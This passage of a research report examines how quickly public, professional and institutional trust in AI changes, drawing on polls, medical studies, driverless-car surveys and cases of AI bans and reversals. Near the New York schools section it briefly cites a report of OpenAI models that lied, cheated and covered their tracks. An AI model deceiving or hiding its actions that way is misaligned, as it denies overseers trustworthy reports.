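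Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the contrast. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers measured their performance without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any effect of AI may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian researchers also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI assistance. If doctors carry that habit into examinations without AI but drop it once they stop using AI altogether, the effect is a loss of vigilance rather than skill.

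This reading fits both studies, but neither proves it. Nobody took AI away from the Polish doctors to see whether they recovered. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they had never depended on it and had nothing to relearn. The inexperienced doctors were still gaining practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest change.

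Learning with AI may even help doctors perform better. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI to those who had trained without it. Those trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, but only six doctors took part, so differences in talent could account for the result.

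These studies measured what doctors found, not how much they trusted the AI. A doctor could become worse at catching its mistakes even if their opinion of it never changed. The remedy for a hospital depends on whether doctors have lost vigilance or skill, since reminders to look carefully won't help a doctor who no longer knows what to look for.

### The dispute over the strike on a school in Minab

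Early in the war that began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Overreliance on AI is one of several explanations offered for the mistake. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system with AI features from the software company Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

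Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

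The officials and Palantir could both be right. Software can work as its maker intended and still produce a bad target from old data, and its users can accept the result too easily. But outdated intelligence would also have misled analysts working without AI. To show that overreliance contributed, investigators would need to establish that the system recommended or endorsed the target, that someone approved the target for that reason, and that this person could have found the mistake with a reasonable check.

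The Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26, and none of this was public. It was also not known how long anyone had spent reviewing the school as a target. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, and planners may have chosen some of the targets long before. Even a finding of overreliance would not show whether the reviewers' trust had changed.

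### Whether overseers swing, drift or stay put

Overseers' trust in the AI they use at work mostly changes slowly or not at all. None of these studies found a group moving quickly from trust to distrust or back, as a student's rating can after a few minutes with a faulty robot. Experience may be part of the reason, because one more error matters less to someone who has already seen a system perform many times. Overseers' jobs also limit how much a change in trust can affect what they do. A screener who stopped trusting the tool would still have needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged case.

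A less comforting reason is that overseers often don't learn of errors. Nobody had told the screeners in Allegheny County about the fault in their tool, so they could hardly have lost trust in it for that reason. Such steady reliance isn't the same as calibrated trust, and it might not last once overseers learn of errors.

No study described here measured the same overseers' trust before and after a well-known failure of a system they used. The Dutch experiment comes closest, but it began only after the scandal. Averages could also hide swings if some judges lost trust in a score while others came to depend on it. It is reasonable to conclude that overseers' trust seldom swings in ordinary work, but not that it would stay steady after a major failure.

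Overseers changed their conduct most sharply after decisions by legislators or managers. Kentucky's judges changed how they set bail because of a new law, and Allegheny's screeners investigated more high-risk cases after the county introduced the tool and its approval rule. If swings in trust affect oversight, they may do so mainly by influencing the people who decide which systems overseers must use.

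## Surveys and news analysis: how fast public trust has moved

Legislators and agency heads answer to the public, so a swing in trust that reaches them from outside government should show up in opinion polls. Since 2021, pollsters have asked Americans the same few questions about AI often enough to show how fast views change. Most of these questions are about worry or expected harm rather than trust itself, and people may worry more about a technology because they think it works.

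### Three American series

Pew Research Center asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). Nearly all of that rise came between 2022 and 2023, when the share went from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

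The 14-point jump is too large to be due to chance. Pew's 2025 survey had a margin of error of 1.6 points either way, according to the Ohio news site Mahoning Matters, so a difference between two such surveys could be due to chance unless it exceeds about 2.3 points. No change since the jump has exceeded 2 points.

A change in question wording probably can't explain the shift either. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that Pew's 2021 question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Roser mentions this wording only for 2021, and the result barely changed between 2021 and 2022.

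Gallup and Bentley University poll Americans on whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of adults chose "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Bentley University's *Public desire for businesses to speak out hits new low* gives a margin of error of 2.1 points for the 2024 survey. The 2025 and 2026 surveys covered about 3,000 people each, and a safer margin is 3 points for each survey and about 4 for the difference between them. The national fall and rise are both about twice the margin for a difference.

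The figures for young adults are less precise. If an eighth of respondents were under 30, that group's margin of error would be nearly three times that of the full sample. The 11-point rise between 2025 and 2026 could then be partly chance, but the 20-point rise over two years could not.

Quinnipiac University's telephone polls show the fastest change. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points.

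| Series and answer | Group | Period | Change | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, more concerned than excited | All adults | 2021–2026 | 37% to 52% | +3 |
| Pew, more concerned than excited | All adults | 2022–2023 | 38% to 52% | +14 |
| Pew, more concerned than excited | All adults | 2023–2026 | 52% to 52% | 0 |
| Pew, more concerned than excited | Under 30 | 2024–2026 | 39% to 55% | +8 |
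| Gallup, more harm than good | All adults | 2023–2025 | 40% to 31% | −4.5 |
| Gallup, more harm than good | All adults | 2025–2026 | 31% to 39% | +8 |
| Gallup, more harm than good | Under 30 | 2024–2026 | 27% to 47% | +10 |
| Quinnipiac, more harm than good in daily life | All adults | 2025–2026 | 44% to 55% | +12 |

Secondhand reports can misstate these trends. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* gives Gallup's 2025 figure as the 2023 figure, which makes a fall and a rise look like a steady climb. The gentic.news article *Pew* (2026), which is marked as AI-generated, reports a steep fall in the share of Americans who expect AI to help society, but Pew's own report contains no such trend.

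### Why the polls disagree about the same year

Between 2025 and 2026, worry about AI rose by 2 points in Pew's series, 8 in Gallup's and 11 in Quinnipiac's. Other pollsters found stable or improving attitudes. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to make society worse rose from 51% in August 2025 to 54% in November, a change small enough to be due to chance. JUST Capital (2026), a nonprofit that surveys people about corporate behavior, reported that optimism about AI grew between fall 2025 and spring 2026.

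The answer options explain part of the disagreement. Roser points out that many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one, as 37% did in Pew's latest survey. Most of the movement in Gallup's series is into and out of the middle answer. Between 2025 and 2026, "more harm" gained 8 points, while "equal amounts" lost 5 and "more good" lost only 3, falling from 12% to 9%. A slight change in opinion can move someone who has long been a little uneasy from "equal amounts" to "more harm", and when many such people switch at once, it can look like a large change in public opinion.

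Pew's steady national figure also hides opposite trends among age groups. Since 2023, concern has risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. A government that tracked only Pew's average over those three years would miss both changes. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) likewise found that older adults accounted for the fall in Gallup's national figure between 2023 and 2025.

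Pew's jump between 2022 and 2023 was large and quick by the standard of 10 points in a year, but it is harder to call a swing, because it has not reversed in three years and people had a good reason to change their opinions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people were learning that AI could do things they had not known about. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes a "sudden movement" in its own international survey between the same two years, which it links to ChatGPT's arrival. Gallup's national series does reverse, but neither of its moves reaches 10 points in a year.

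The evidence for a swing in trust is stronger among young Americans. Their worry about AI rose by 8 to 10 points a year for two years in two independent survey series, and Quinnipiac's poll suggests that the rest of the public may have begun to worry more too. Whether this counts as a swing in trust depends on what they are worried about.

### Use has grown faster than trust

People who worry about AI increasingly use it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33% of American adults used chatbots in 2024 and 49% in February 2026. Pew changed the question in between. The earlier version asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, while the later version asked whether people ever use one. But the growth is real, because the share who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 34% between 2023 and 2025, before the wording changed.

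Gallup found that the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then slipped to 27% in 2026. AI use rose both while this trust was growing and while it was declining. The change in the last year was much sharper among adults under 30. The share with at least some trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

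Trust in AI output seems not to have changed much. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that the share of Americans who use AI for research rose from 37% to 51% between Quinnipiac's two polls, while trust stayed flat, with only 21% trusting the results.

People who use AI more often tend to trust it more. In November 2025, NORC found that 80% of those who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides, compared with 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who had never used it. NORC concludes that trust and use reinforce each other, much as Lee and See's loop predicts.

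Trust doesn't appear to have risen with use in 2025, however. The share of Americans who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April to 38% in November. If each group of users had trusted AI as much in April as it did in November, the growth in use alone would have raised overall trust from about 43% to 50%. NORC didn't measure trust in April, but Quinnipiac's figures, which cover most of the same period, stayed flat. More likely, people who already trusted AI took it up first, and warier people followed, perhaps because their work or studies required it.

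Half of Americans now use chatbots, including many who tell pollsters that AI does more harm than good. A company would therefore be wrong to take rising use as proof that its customers are content, and a regulator would be wrong to take rising worry as proof that people will stop using AI.

### Confidence in regulation changed sides

The biggest change in Pew's 2026 report concerns the government. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Among Democrats the share rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. (Both groups include people who lean toward the party.)

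The presidency changed hands in January 2025, and people tend to trust a government run by their own side. This may explain why regulation came to look much worse to one party and better to the other, which no change in AI could have done. Smith's data show a similar rise in confidence in the executive branch after a new president took office. Distrust of the federal government in general also grew, from 69% to 74% in a year, according to Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026).

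But party loyalty may not be the whole explanation, because policy changed too. The new administration reversed earlier oversight measures and favored deregulation (The Washington Times, 2026). That gave Democrats who wanted strict rules a reason to lose confidence and Republicans who feared clumsy ones a reason to gain it. Each group's trust may have followed how well regulation matched its preferences, in which case the 20-point change would not count as a swing.

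Democrats have also replaced Republicans as the party more worried about AI itself, though more slowly. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2023, and the parties were level by 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Roser reports that by June 2026 Democrats were more worried, by 56% to 49%. Opinions about AI are coming to depend on party, which could make them steadier within each party but more likely to change when a different party takes power.

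The question about regulation also doesn't measure what people want. Someone who lacks confidence in the government may want stronger rules, better-run agencies or no rules at all, and a legislator can't tell which from the 67%.

### Britain, Japan and the wider world

Americans are unusually worried about AI, and levels of worry vary widely between countries. The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous or excited, and they can say yes to both. Across 32 countries in 2026, an average of 50% were nervous and 51% excited. In Great Britain, 62% were nervous and 29% excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. In Japan, 31% were nervous and 47% excited, according to Washinmura's *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026). People in the two countries can use many of the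 same systems, so differences in the technology can hardly explain a gap of this size.

British excitement about AI fell by 8 points in a year, about as fast as Gallup's "more harm" figure rose. Ipsos suggests that AI may not be living up to the hype, in which case the fall would correct earlier overconfidence. In 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos (2026) surveyed in both years, people were less likely than in 2025 to think AI brings more benefits than drawbacks. This is weak evidence of an international decline, because if each country were equally likely to go up or down, 17 or more would go down about one time in six. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that opinion in many countries had become more favorable between 2022 and 2025.

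### What one death did to the fear of driverless cars

Annual surveys are badly suited to measuring the effect of a single incident, because that requires asking the same question shortly before and shortly after it. AAA, the American motoring association, did this by chance. It asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, and it had just finished a survey when a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

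| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

*Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that fear of self-driving cars rose by 10 points in four months. The surveys were fairly small. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for a later survey of 888 drivers, and two surveys of that size would need to differ by about 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The rise was larger than that, though the death may not have caused all of it, since there had been other widely reported crashes.

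Millennials' views changed most, with the share afraid of self-driving cars rising from 49% to 64%, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). They had been the quickest to embrace the technology, so the crash probably contradicted their expectations more than other people's. We would expect the same result if trust were a running tally of successes and failures.

The fear hardly faded in the first year. Los Angeles Times' *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds* (2019) puts the share of Americans who were afraid at 71%, a fall well within the margin of error. In the driving-simulator experiment, by contrast, trust returned after participants saw the car work again, overtaking one more vehicle. Very few Americans had ridden in a driverless car by 2019, so most had no experience that could correct the impression left by the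 news. As the hot stove effect implies, avoiding the cars also kept people from gaining that experience.

In AAA's surveys, fear of self-driving cars was down to 55% by 2022, which would be a decline of 4 or 5 points a year. Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports that it then rose to 68% in 2023, and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that it fell to 66% and 61% in the next two years. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey* says the 2019 survey was conducted by telephone, while most people answered the 2025 one online, so the change of method could explain some of the later movement. Still, the 2023 rise was larger than the 2018 one, which is a reason not to attribute every 10-point change to the crash that preceded it.

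The 2018 change was large and quick. The death was evidence about the safety of Uber's test cars, but AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, and most other companies' cars were as safe in April as they had been in December. At least some of the added fear was probably algorithmic transference, in which people treat one system's failure as evidence about the rest.

The series also helps to explain why different kinds of evidence differ on how fast trust moves. If AAA had skipped its December 2017 survey, its results would show only a fall in fear from 78% to 73% over a year in which a driverless car killed someone, and would miss both the 15-point fall and the 10-point rise. Pew, Gallup and Ipsos survey opinion on AI about once a year, so they could be missing swings of the same size.

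### Whether the news makes people afraid

Theories of moral panic say the news media play a leading part in spreading alarm, but few researchers have compared what people read with what they come to think. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) did this for ChatGPT in the Netherlands in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*. They divided the start of a panic into two steps, in which the press and the public first decide that a technology is important and then increasingly describe it as a threat.

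The researchers collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT in Dutch newspapers and on news sites between January and October 2023. A language model rated every sentence about ChatGPT as positive, negative or neutral, and its ratings of 100 sentences agreed fairly well with a human's. Over the same months, the researchers surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times, with 1,212 people in the first survey and 750 in the last. They asked people whether they had heard of ChatGPT and had them rate, from 1 to 7, whether it would make society worse or better. They estimated each person's exposure to news about ChatGPT from the outlets that person usually read and what those outlets had published in the four weeks before each survey.

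The share of people who had heard of ChatGPT rose quickly, from 56% in the first of these surveys to 88% in the last. News coverage played a part. Among people who didn't yet know of ChatGPT, the researchers' model predicts that 54% of those with high exposure to coverage would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure.

The second step didn't happen. The number of articles rose and then declined, but their tone did not become more negative. The share of negative sentences fell a little, while the share of neutral ones grew. People's views became slightly more positive in the main statistical analysis, though the average answer hardly changed between the first survey and the last (3.58, 3.32, 3.54 and 3.59). The analysis predicts each answer from the person's previous one, so it effectively starts with the second survey, when views were at their lowest.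 Newcomers may have caused that dip, because only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the question, and many of them had only just heard of it.

Reading more negative coverage had an estimated effect close to zero on people's opinions of ChatGPT. Given the margin of error, a typical difference in exposure could have lowered a person's answer by about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, but probably not by much more.

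That result is less conclusive than it looks. Dubèl and colleagues knew which outlets people usually read, but not which articles, and a crude measure of exposure tends to make a real effect look smaller. They also compared people with different reading habits. If every outlet covered a story, it could have worried everyone equally, and the comparison would have missed the effect.

Dubèl and colleagues offer three explanations for the lack of panic about ChatGPT. ChatGPT may differ from earlier technologies because it mainly affects highly skilled workers, while panics usually concern vulnerable groups. Journalists and politicians may have learned to respond more calmly. Or the panic may not have come yet, perhaps because few children were using chatbots in 2023.

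Ten months of evidence from the Netherlands is enough to refute the claim that a new technology always sets off a panic in the press as soon as it becomes popular, but it doesn't rule out a panic later or in another country. The public was less calm in the United States, where Pew's measure of concern rose by 14 points between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. The Dutch panel may also have been calmer than the Dutch public, since people who join online panels tend to be at ease with technology.

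### Whether 2026 looks like a moral panic

Three years later, American opinion meets more of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria. Polls clearly show concern, even about the most extreme risks. Roser reports that in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. There is also partial consensus, because about half of each party is more concerned than excited and only about one in ten is more excited than concerned. People agree less about what the threat is. Some worry about their jobs and others about their personal data or electricity bills, problems that have different remedies.

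Hostility used to be the criterion that AI fitted worst, but many people now direct it at data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

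Data centers can lose almost every local vote even when about a third of voters would accept them, because opposition from about 65% of voters in each town is enough to produce that result. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organized.

The votes are even weaker evidence about trust in AI. Opponents mostly cite utility bills, water use and air pollution, and they could raise the same objections to a factory. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could still vote against a data center. Anger at AI companies may have increased the majorities, but the results can't show by how much.

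In Pew's series, concern has stayed at its new level for three years, which fits badly with volatility, since a panic should erupt and then subside. Among young adults, concern has risen with each survey since 2024. Familiarity hasn't calmed people as Grady and Castro expected. Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users of AI, and their worry has grown the most. This doesn't prove that using AI makes people worried, since NORC found that daily users were the most hopeful group and that no group of users changed its views between August and November 2025.

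### Whether worry kept pace with events

The remaining criterion is disproportion, and everything else depends on it. Gallup's surveys indicate that people think AI works better than it used to. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who say AI performs worse than people fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for medical advice. Yet the share who think AI does more harm than good rose over the past year. Disproportion would be simple to test if people were losing trust because they thought AI worked badly, since AI systems have improved.

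The two opinions are consistent if people's main worry is being replaced. In 2026, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. A more capable system is a greater threat to someone's job, so better performance can reasonably cause more worry. Under the mismatch test, which compares trust with how well a system does its task, this worry would look like an error even though it may be sound. Whether it is exaggerated depends on what happens to employment, and experts disagree about that. McClain and Park cite both warnings that AI threatens jobs and arguments that it is creating them.

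The timing of worry about misuse is easier to compare with events. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and many are thought to involve AI, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026).

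These attacks can't have caused the rise in worry recorded in the American series, because the 2026 surveys took place between March and June, before this particular harm grew. People may have been reacting to something else, such as the prospect of losing work, or they may have expected trouble. If worry jumps in the 2027 surveys, part of the jump may be a response to real attacks, so it would be wrong to call all of it a swing.

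## Case reports: bans, suspensions and reversals after AI incidents

Annual polls can miss the public's reaction to a single accident, but official decisions have dates. Readers can use those dates to work out how long an institution took to act, what it knew at the time and whether it later reversed its decision.

Five cases come up often in arguments about trust in AI. In August 2020 England abandoned an algorithm that had graded students after the government canceled their exams because of COVID-19. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and welcomed it in May. In March 2023 OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for a month because of an order from the country's data-protection regulator, the Garante. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors. New Orleans and Virginia banned police use of facial recognition,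 and both loosened their bans in 2022. In a newer case, New York City's schools stopped younger students from using generative AI for a year in September 2026.

### How quickly institutions acted

| Case | What set it off | Days to decision | What the decider knew | Decision | Reversal | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, exam grades | Results, August 13, 2020 | 4 | Odd individual grades, earlier expert warnings | Teachers' grades replace lower calculated ones, August 17 | None | The faults were real, but top grades rose by half |
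| New York schools, 2023 | ChatGPT's release, November 30, 2022 | 34 | Educators' worries, no trials | Block on school devices and networks, January 3 | Withdrawn May 18, after 135 days | Harm from unrestricted use, little from a hints-only version |
| Italy, ChatGPT | Data breach, March 20, 2023 | 10 | The breach, signs of unlawful data collection | Stop to processing Italians' data, March 30 | Service back April 28, after 29 days, on conditions | OpenAI changed its privacy practices |
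| California, Cruise | Crash, October 2, 2023 | 22 | Full video, Cruise's omission | Suspension of driverless permits, October 24 | None | Cruise admitted filing a false report |
| New Orleans, facial recognition | News of hidden police use, November 2020 | About 30 | Police had denied using it for years | Ban, December 17, 2020 | Loosened July 21, 2022, after 581 days | Police later broke the looser rules |
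| Virginia, facial recognition | No single incident | – | General concerns | Ban unless legislators authorize use, April 7, 2021 | Replaced April 27, 2022, after 385 days | Unclear |
| New York schools, 2026 | No single incident; council members' letter in June | About 84 | Little data on AI use in schools | One-year moratorium through 8th grade, September 2 | In force | Too early |

How quickly an institution appears to have responded depends on which event is counted as the start. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, dropped its algorithm 4 days after students saw their grades. But *Exam Results 2020* (MacNamara, 2020), a Cabinet Office memo written a week later, lists earlier warnings. The head of a large group of schools had written to officials 54 days before the reversal, and an expert at the exam board Cambridge Assessment had written 17 days before it. California acted 22 days after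 the Cruise crash but only 11 days after it received the complete video.

Institutions responded to clear events within four days to about five weeks, fast enough for every decision to fall between two annual polls. Reversing a decision usually took longer, from 29 days in Italy to 19 months in New Orleans. An institution can therefore lose trust in a system as quickly as the public does, while its rules stay in place long after the alarm has faded.

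### Responses to withheld information

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise met with officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to an order on driverless testing from the California DMV (2023), the company did not disclose the pullover, which had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

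California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (October 24, 2023) suspended Cruise's permit to offer driverless rides to the public after a crash in which a Cruise car made an injured person's situation worse. According to the order, Cruise had left that part of the crash out of its account to the DMV. The omission was evidence about the company as well as the car, and arguably mattered more than the crash itself. Regulators learn about most incidents from the firms they regulate, so they can't judge how far to trust a car if its maker leaves out the worst part of a crash. Cruise said it had shared the video of the crash promptly, but in November 2024 it admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

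The California DMV suspended only Cruise, and *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no time limit. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the United States, while its competitor Waymo kept its permits, went on carrying passengers in San Francisco and later expanded to other cities. The public had distinguished less between companies after Uber's fatal crash in 2018, when fear of self-driving cars in general rose. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding the business. The suspension had given competitors a long time to get ahead, but it wasn't necessarily what ended the company.

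The New Orleans ban also followed the discovery of concealment, this time by the police using the technology rather than by its developer. The city council had repeatedly delayed a surveillance ordinance for a year. It passed the law a month after a local news site reported that police had been using facial recognition despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition* (2020). Although the discovery wasn't evidence about the software's accuracy, it showed that the council couldn't rely on the police to disclose what they were using, which is a sound reason to withdraw permission until someone can check.

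### Pauses with conditions for return

The Italian order, often called a ban on ChatGPT, restricted what OpenAI could do with data. *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), by the news agency AGI, reports that the regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data until it complied with privacy law. The report also mentions a March 20 breach that had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. OpenAI then blocked Italian users itself and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body.

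OpenAI had already fixed the bug behind the breach when the order arrived. The breach drew attention to ChatGPT, but the regulator's main complaint was that OpenAI had collected personal data unlawfully, a practice that long predated the breach. *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante Privacy, 2023) records that the regulator's president issued the order alone under an urgency procedure, and that the full board ratified it nine days later.

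On April 11 the regulator set out what OpenAI had to do by April 30 to have the order suspended, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. The demands included a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and age checks. ChatGPT returned on April 28. The complaint had never been about the model's accuracy, which had not improved since March. OpenAI had changed the practices at issue, so the return of the service was not an admission that the order had been a mistake. Setting conditions for resuming use helped, because both sides knew what would bring the service back, and it was back within a month. The EU AI Act's rule on suspension has no such conditions.

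Virginia's ban also allowed for a reversal, though on vaguer terms. The law barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless the legislature explicitly authorized it. The House of Delegates passed the bill 99 to 1, and it became law on April 7, 2021, according to BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 2031* (2021). Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reports that legislators voted to lift the blanket ban eight months after it took effect.

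Virginia's new law was more than a repeal, although such a quick change looks like a swing. Legislators used the year to replace a general ban with a test that a product can pass or fail. According to Plural Policy's *SB 741* (2022), the bill became law on April 27, 2022, and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to have evaluated any software that police used. The software needed a true positive rate of at least 98%. The Code of Virginia also requires yearly independent assessments and required the State Police to publish a model policy by January 1, 2023.

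The 98% true-positive standard is an incomplete test of facial recognition software. It measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database, but not how often it names an innocent person when the suspect isn't in the database, which is the mistake most likely to lead to a wrongful arrest. A police force whose software meets the standard could still need a detective to confirm every match.

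### New York's second pause

In *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the NYC Mayor's Office announced a moratorium on generative AI use in school by students through 8th grade for the 2026–27 school year. The rule covers nearly 600,000 children, with exceptions for some students, including those who need assistive technology because of a disability. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in five supervised pilots, and a group of parents, teachers, students and experts will report on the results. However, the pilots won't test AI use in the grades covered by the moratorium.

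The decision followed months of pressure rather than a single incident. Fordham (2026) reports that 29 members of the City Council had called for an immediate pause in June. One state legislator quoted in the mayor's announcement praised the policy by citing a report about OpenAI models that lied, cheated and covered their tracks. The legislator's argument resembles algorithmic transference, since such behavior is a serious matter for OpenAI but is little evidence of whether a reading tutor helps a nine-year-old.

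The pilots are in high schools, but the moratorium applies to younger children. After a year the city will know more about how teenagers use five products, but very little about what the younger children gained or lost. Comparing with earlier years won't help much, because officials admitted they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). The city could rely on studies from elsewhere. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone that randomly assigned 48 grade 7 and 8 mathematics classrooms either to use an AI tutor in half of their weekly lessons or to carry on as before. New York could have learned more from the pause by running a similar trial in a few of its own schools.

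Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, calls New York's decision another about-face and quotes critics on both sides. One called it a "knee-jerk reaction" that would leave poor children behind, while a parents' group complained that the screen-time limits were only recommendations and that teenagers in the pilots would be guinea pigs. Los Angeles announced a wider moratorium the same day, covering students of all ages on district-owned devices. Since the two announcements came within hours of each other, a shared backlash against technology in schools explains them better than one district copying the other.

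### Decisions simply undone

New York City's education department confirmed on January 3, 2023, that it had blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks. It cited "negative impacts on student learning" and worries about safety and accuracy, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. ChatGPT was five weeks old, so nobody could have measured its effect on learning. The department didn't announce a study or say what would end the block.

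David Banks, then the schools chancellor, withdrew New York City's school ban on ChatGPT on May 18 in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* (Banks, 2023). He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential, but that the initial caution had been justified. He cited conversations with technology companies and with teachers who were already using AI. The department had gone from fear to enthusiasm in 135 days on about the same evidence. The teachers could say what was possible in a classroom, but the department still had no measurements of what students learned.

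Less changed in practice than the headlines suggested. ChatGPT had been on a list of restricted websites that also included YouTube and Netflix, and any school could ask for access. The block applied only to the department's devices and networks, so students could still use ChatGPT at home. Anyone counting bans and reversals would record two large changes in conduct here, although many students probably didn't notice either one.

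Later research partly supports both decisions. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse when they later had to work without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which a human-supervised AI tutor helped students correct their misconceptions as well as human tutors did. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a benefit for older students. How a school sets up the tool matters, and a rule that simply blocks or welcomes ChatGPT doesn't address that.

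New Orleans reversed its facial recognition ban on weak evidence too. On July 21, 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let police request searches in violent crime investigations (Police Magazine, *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition*, 2022). The ACLU of Louisiana, which opposed the change, said that both the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted having no evidence that it would reduce violence.

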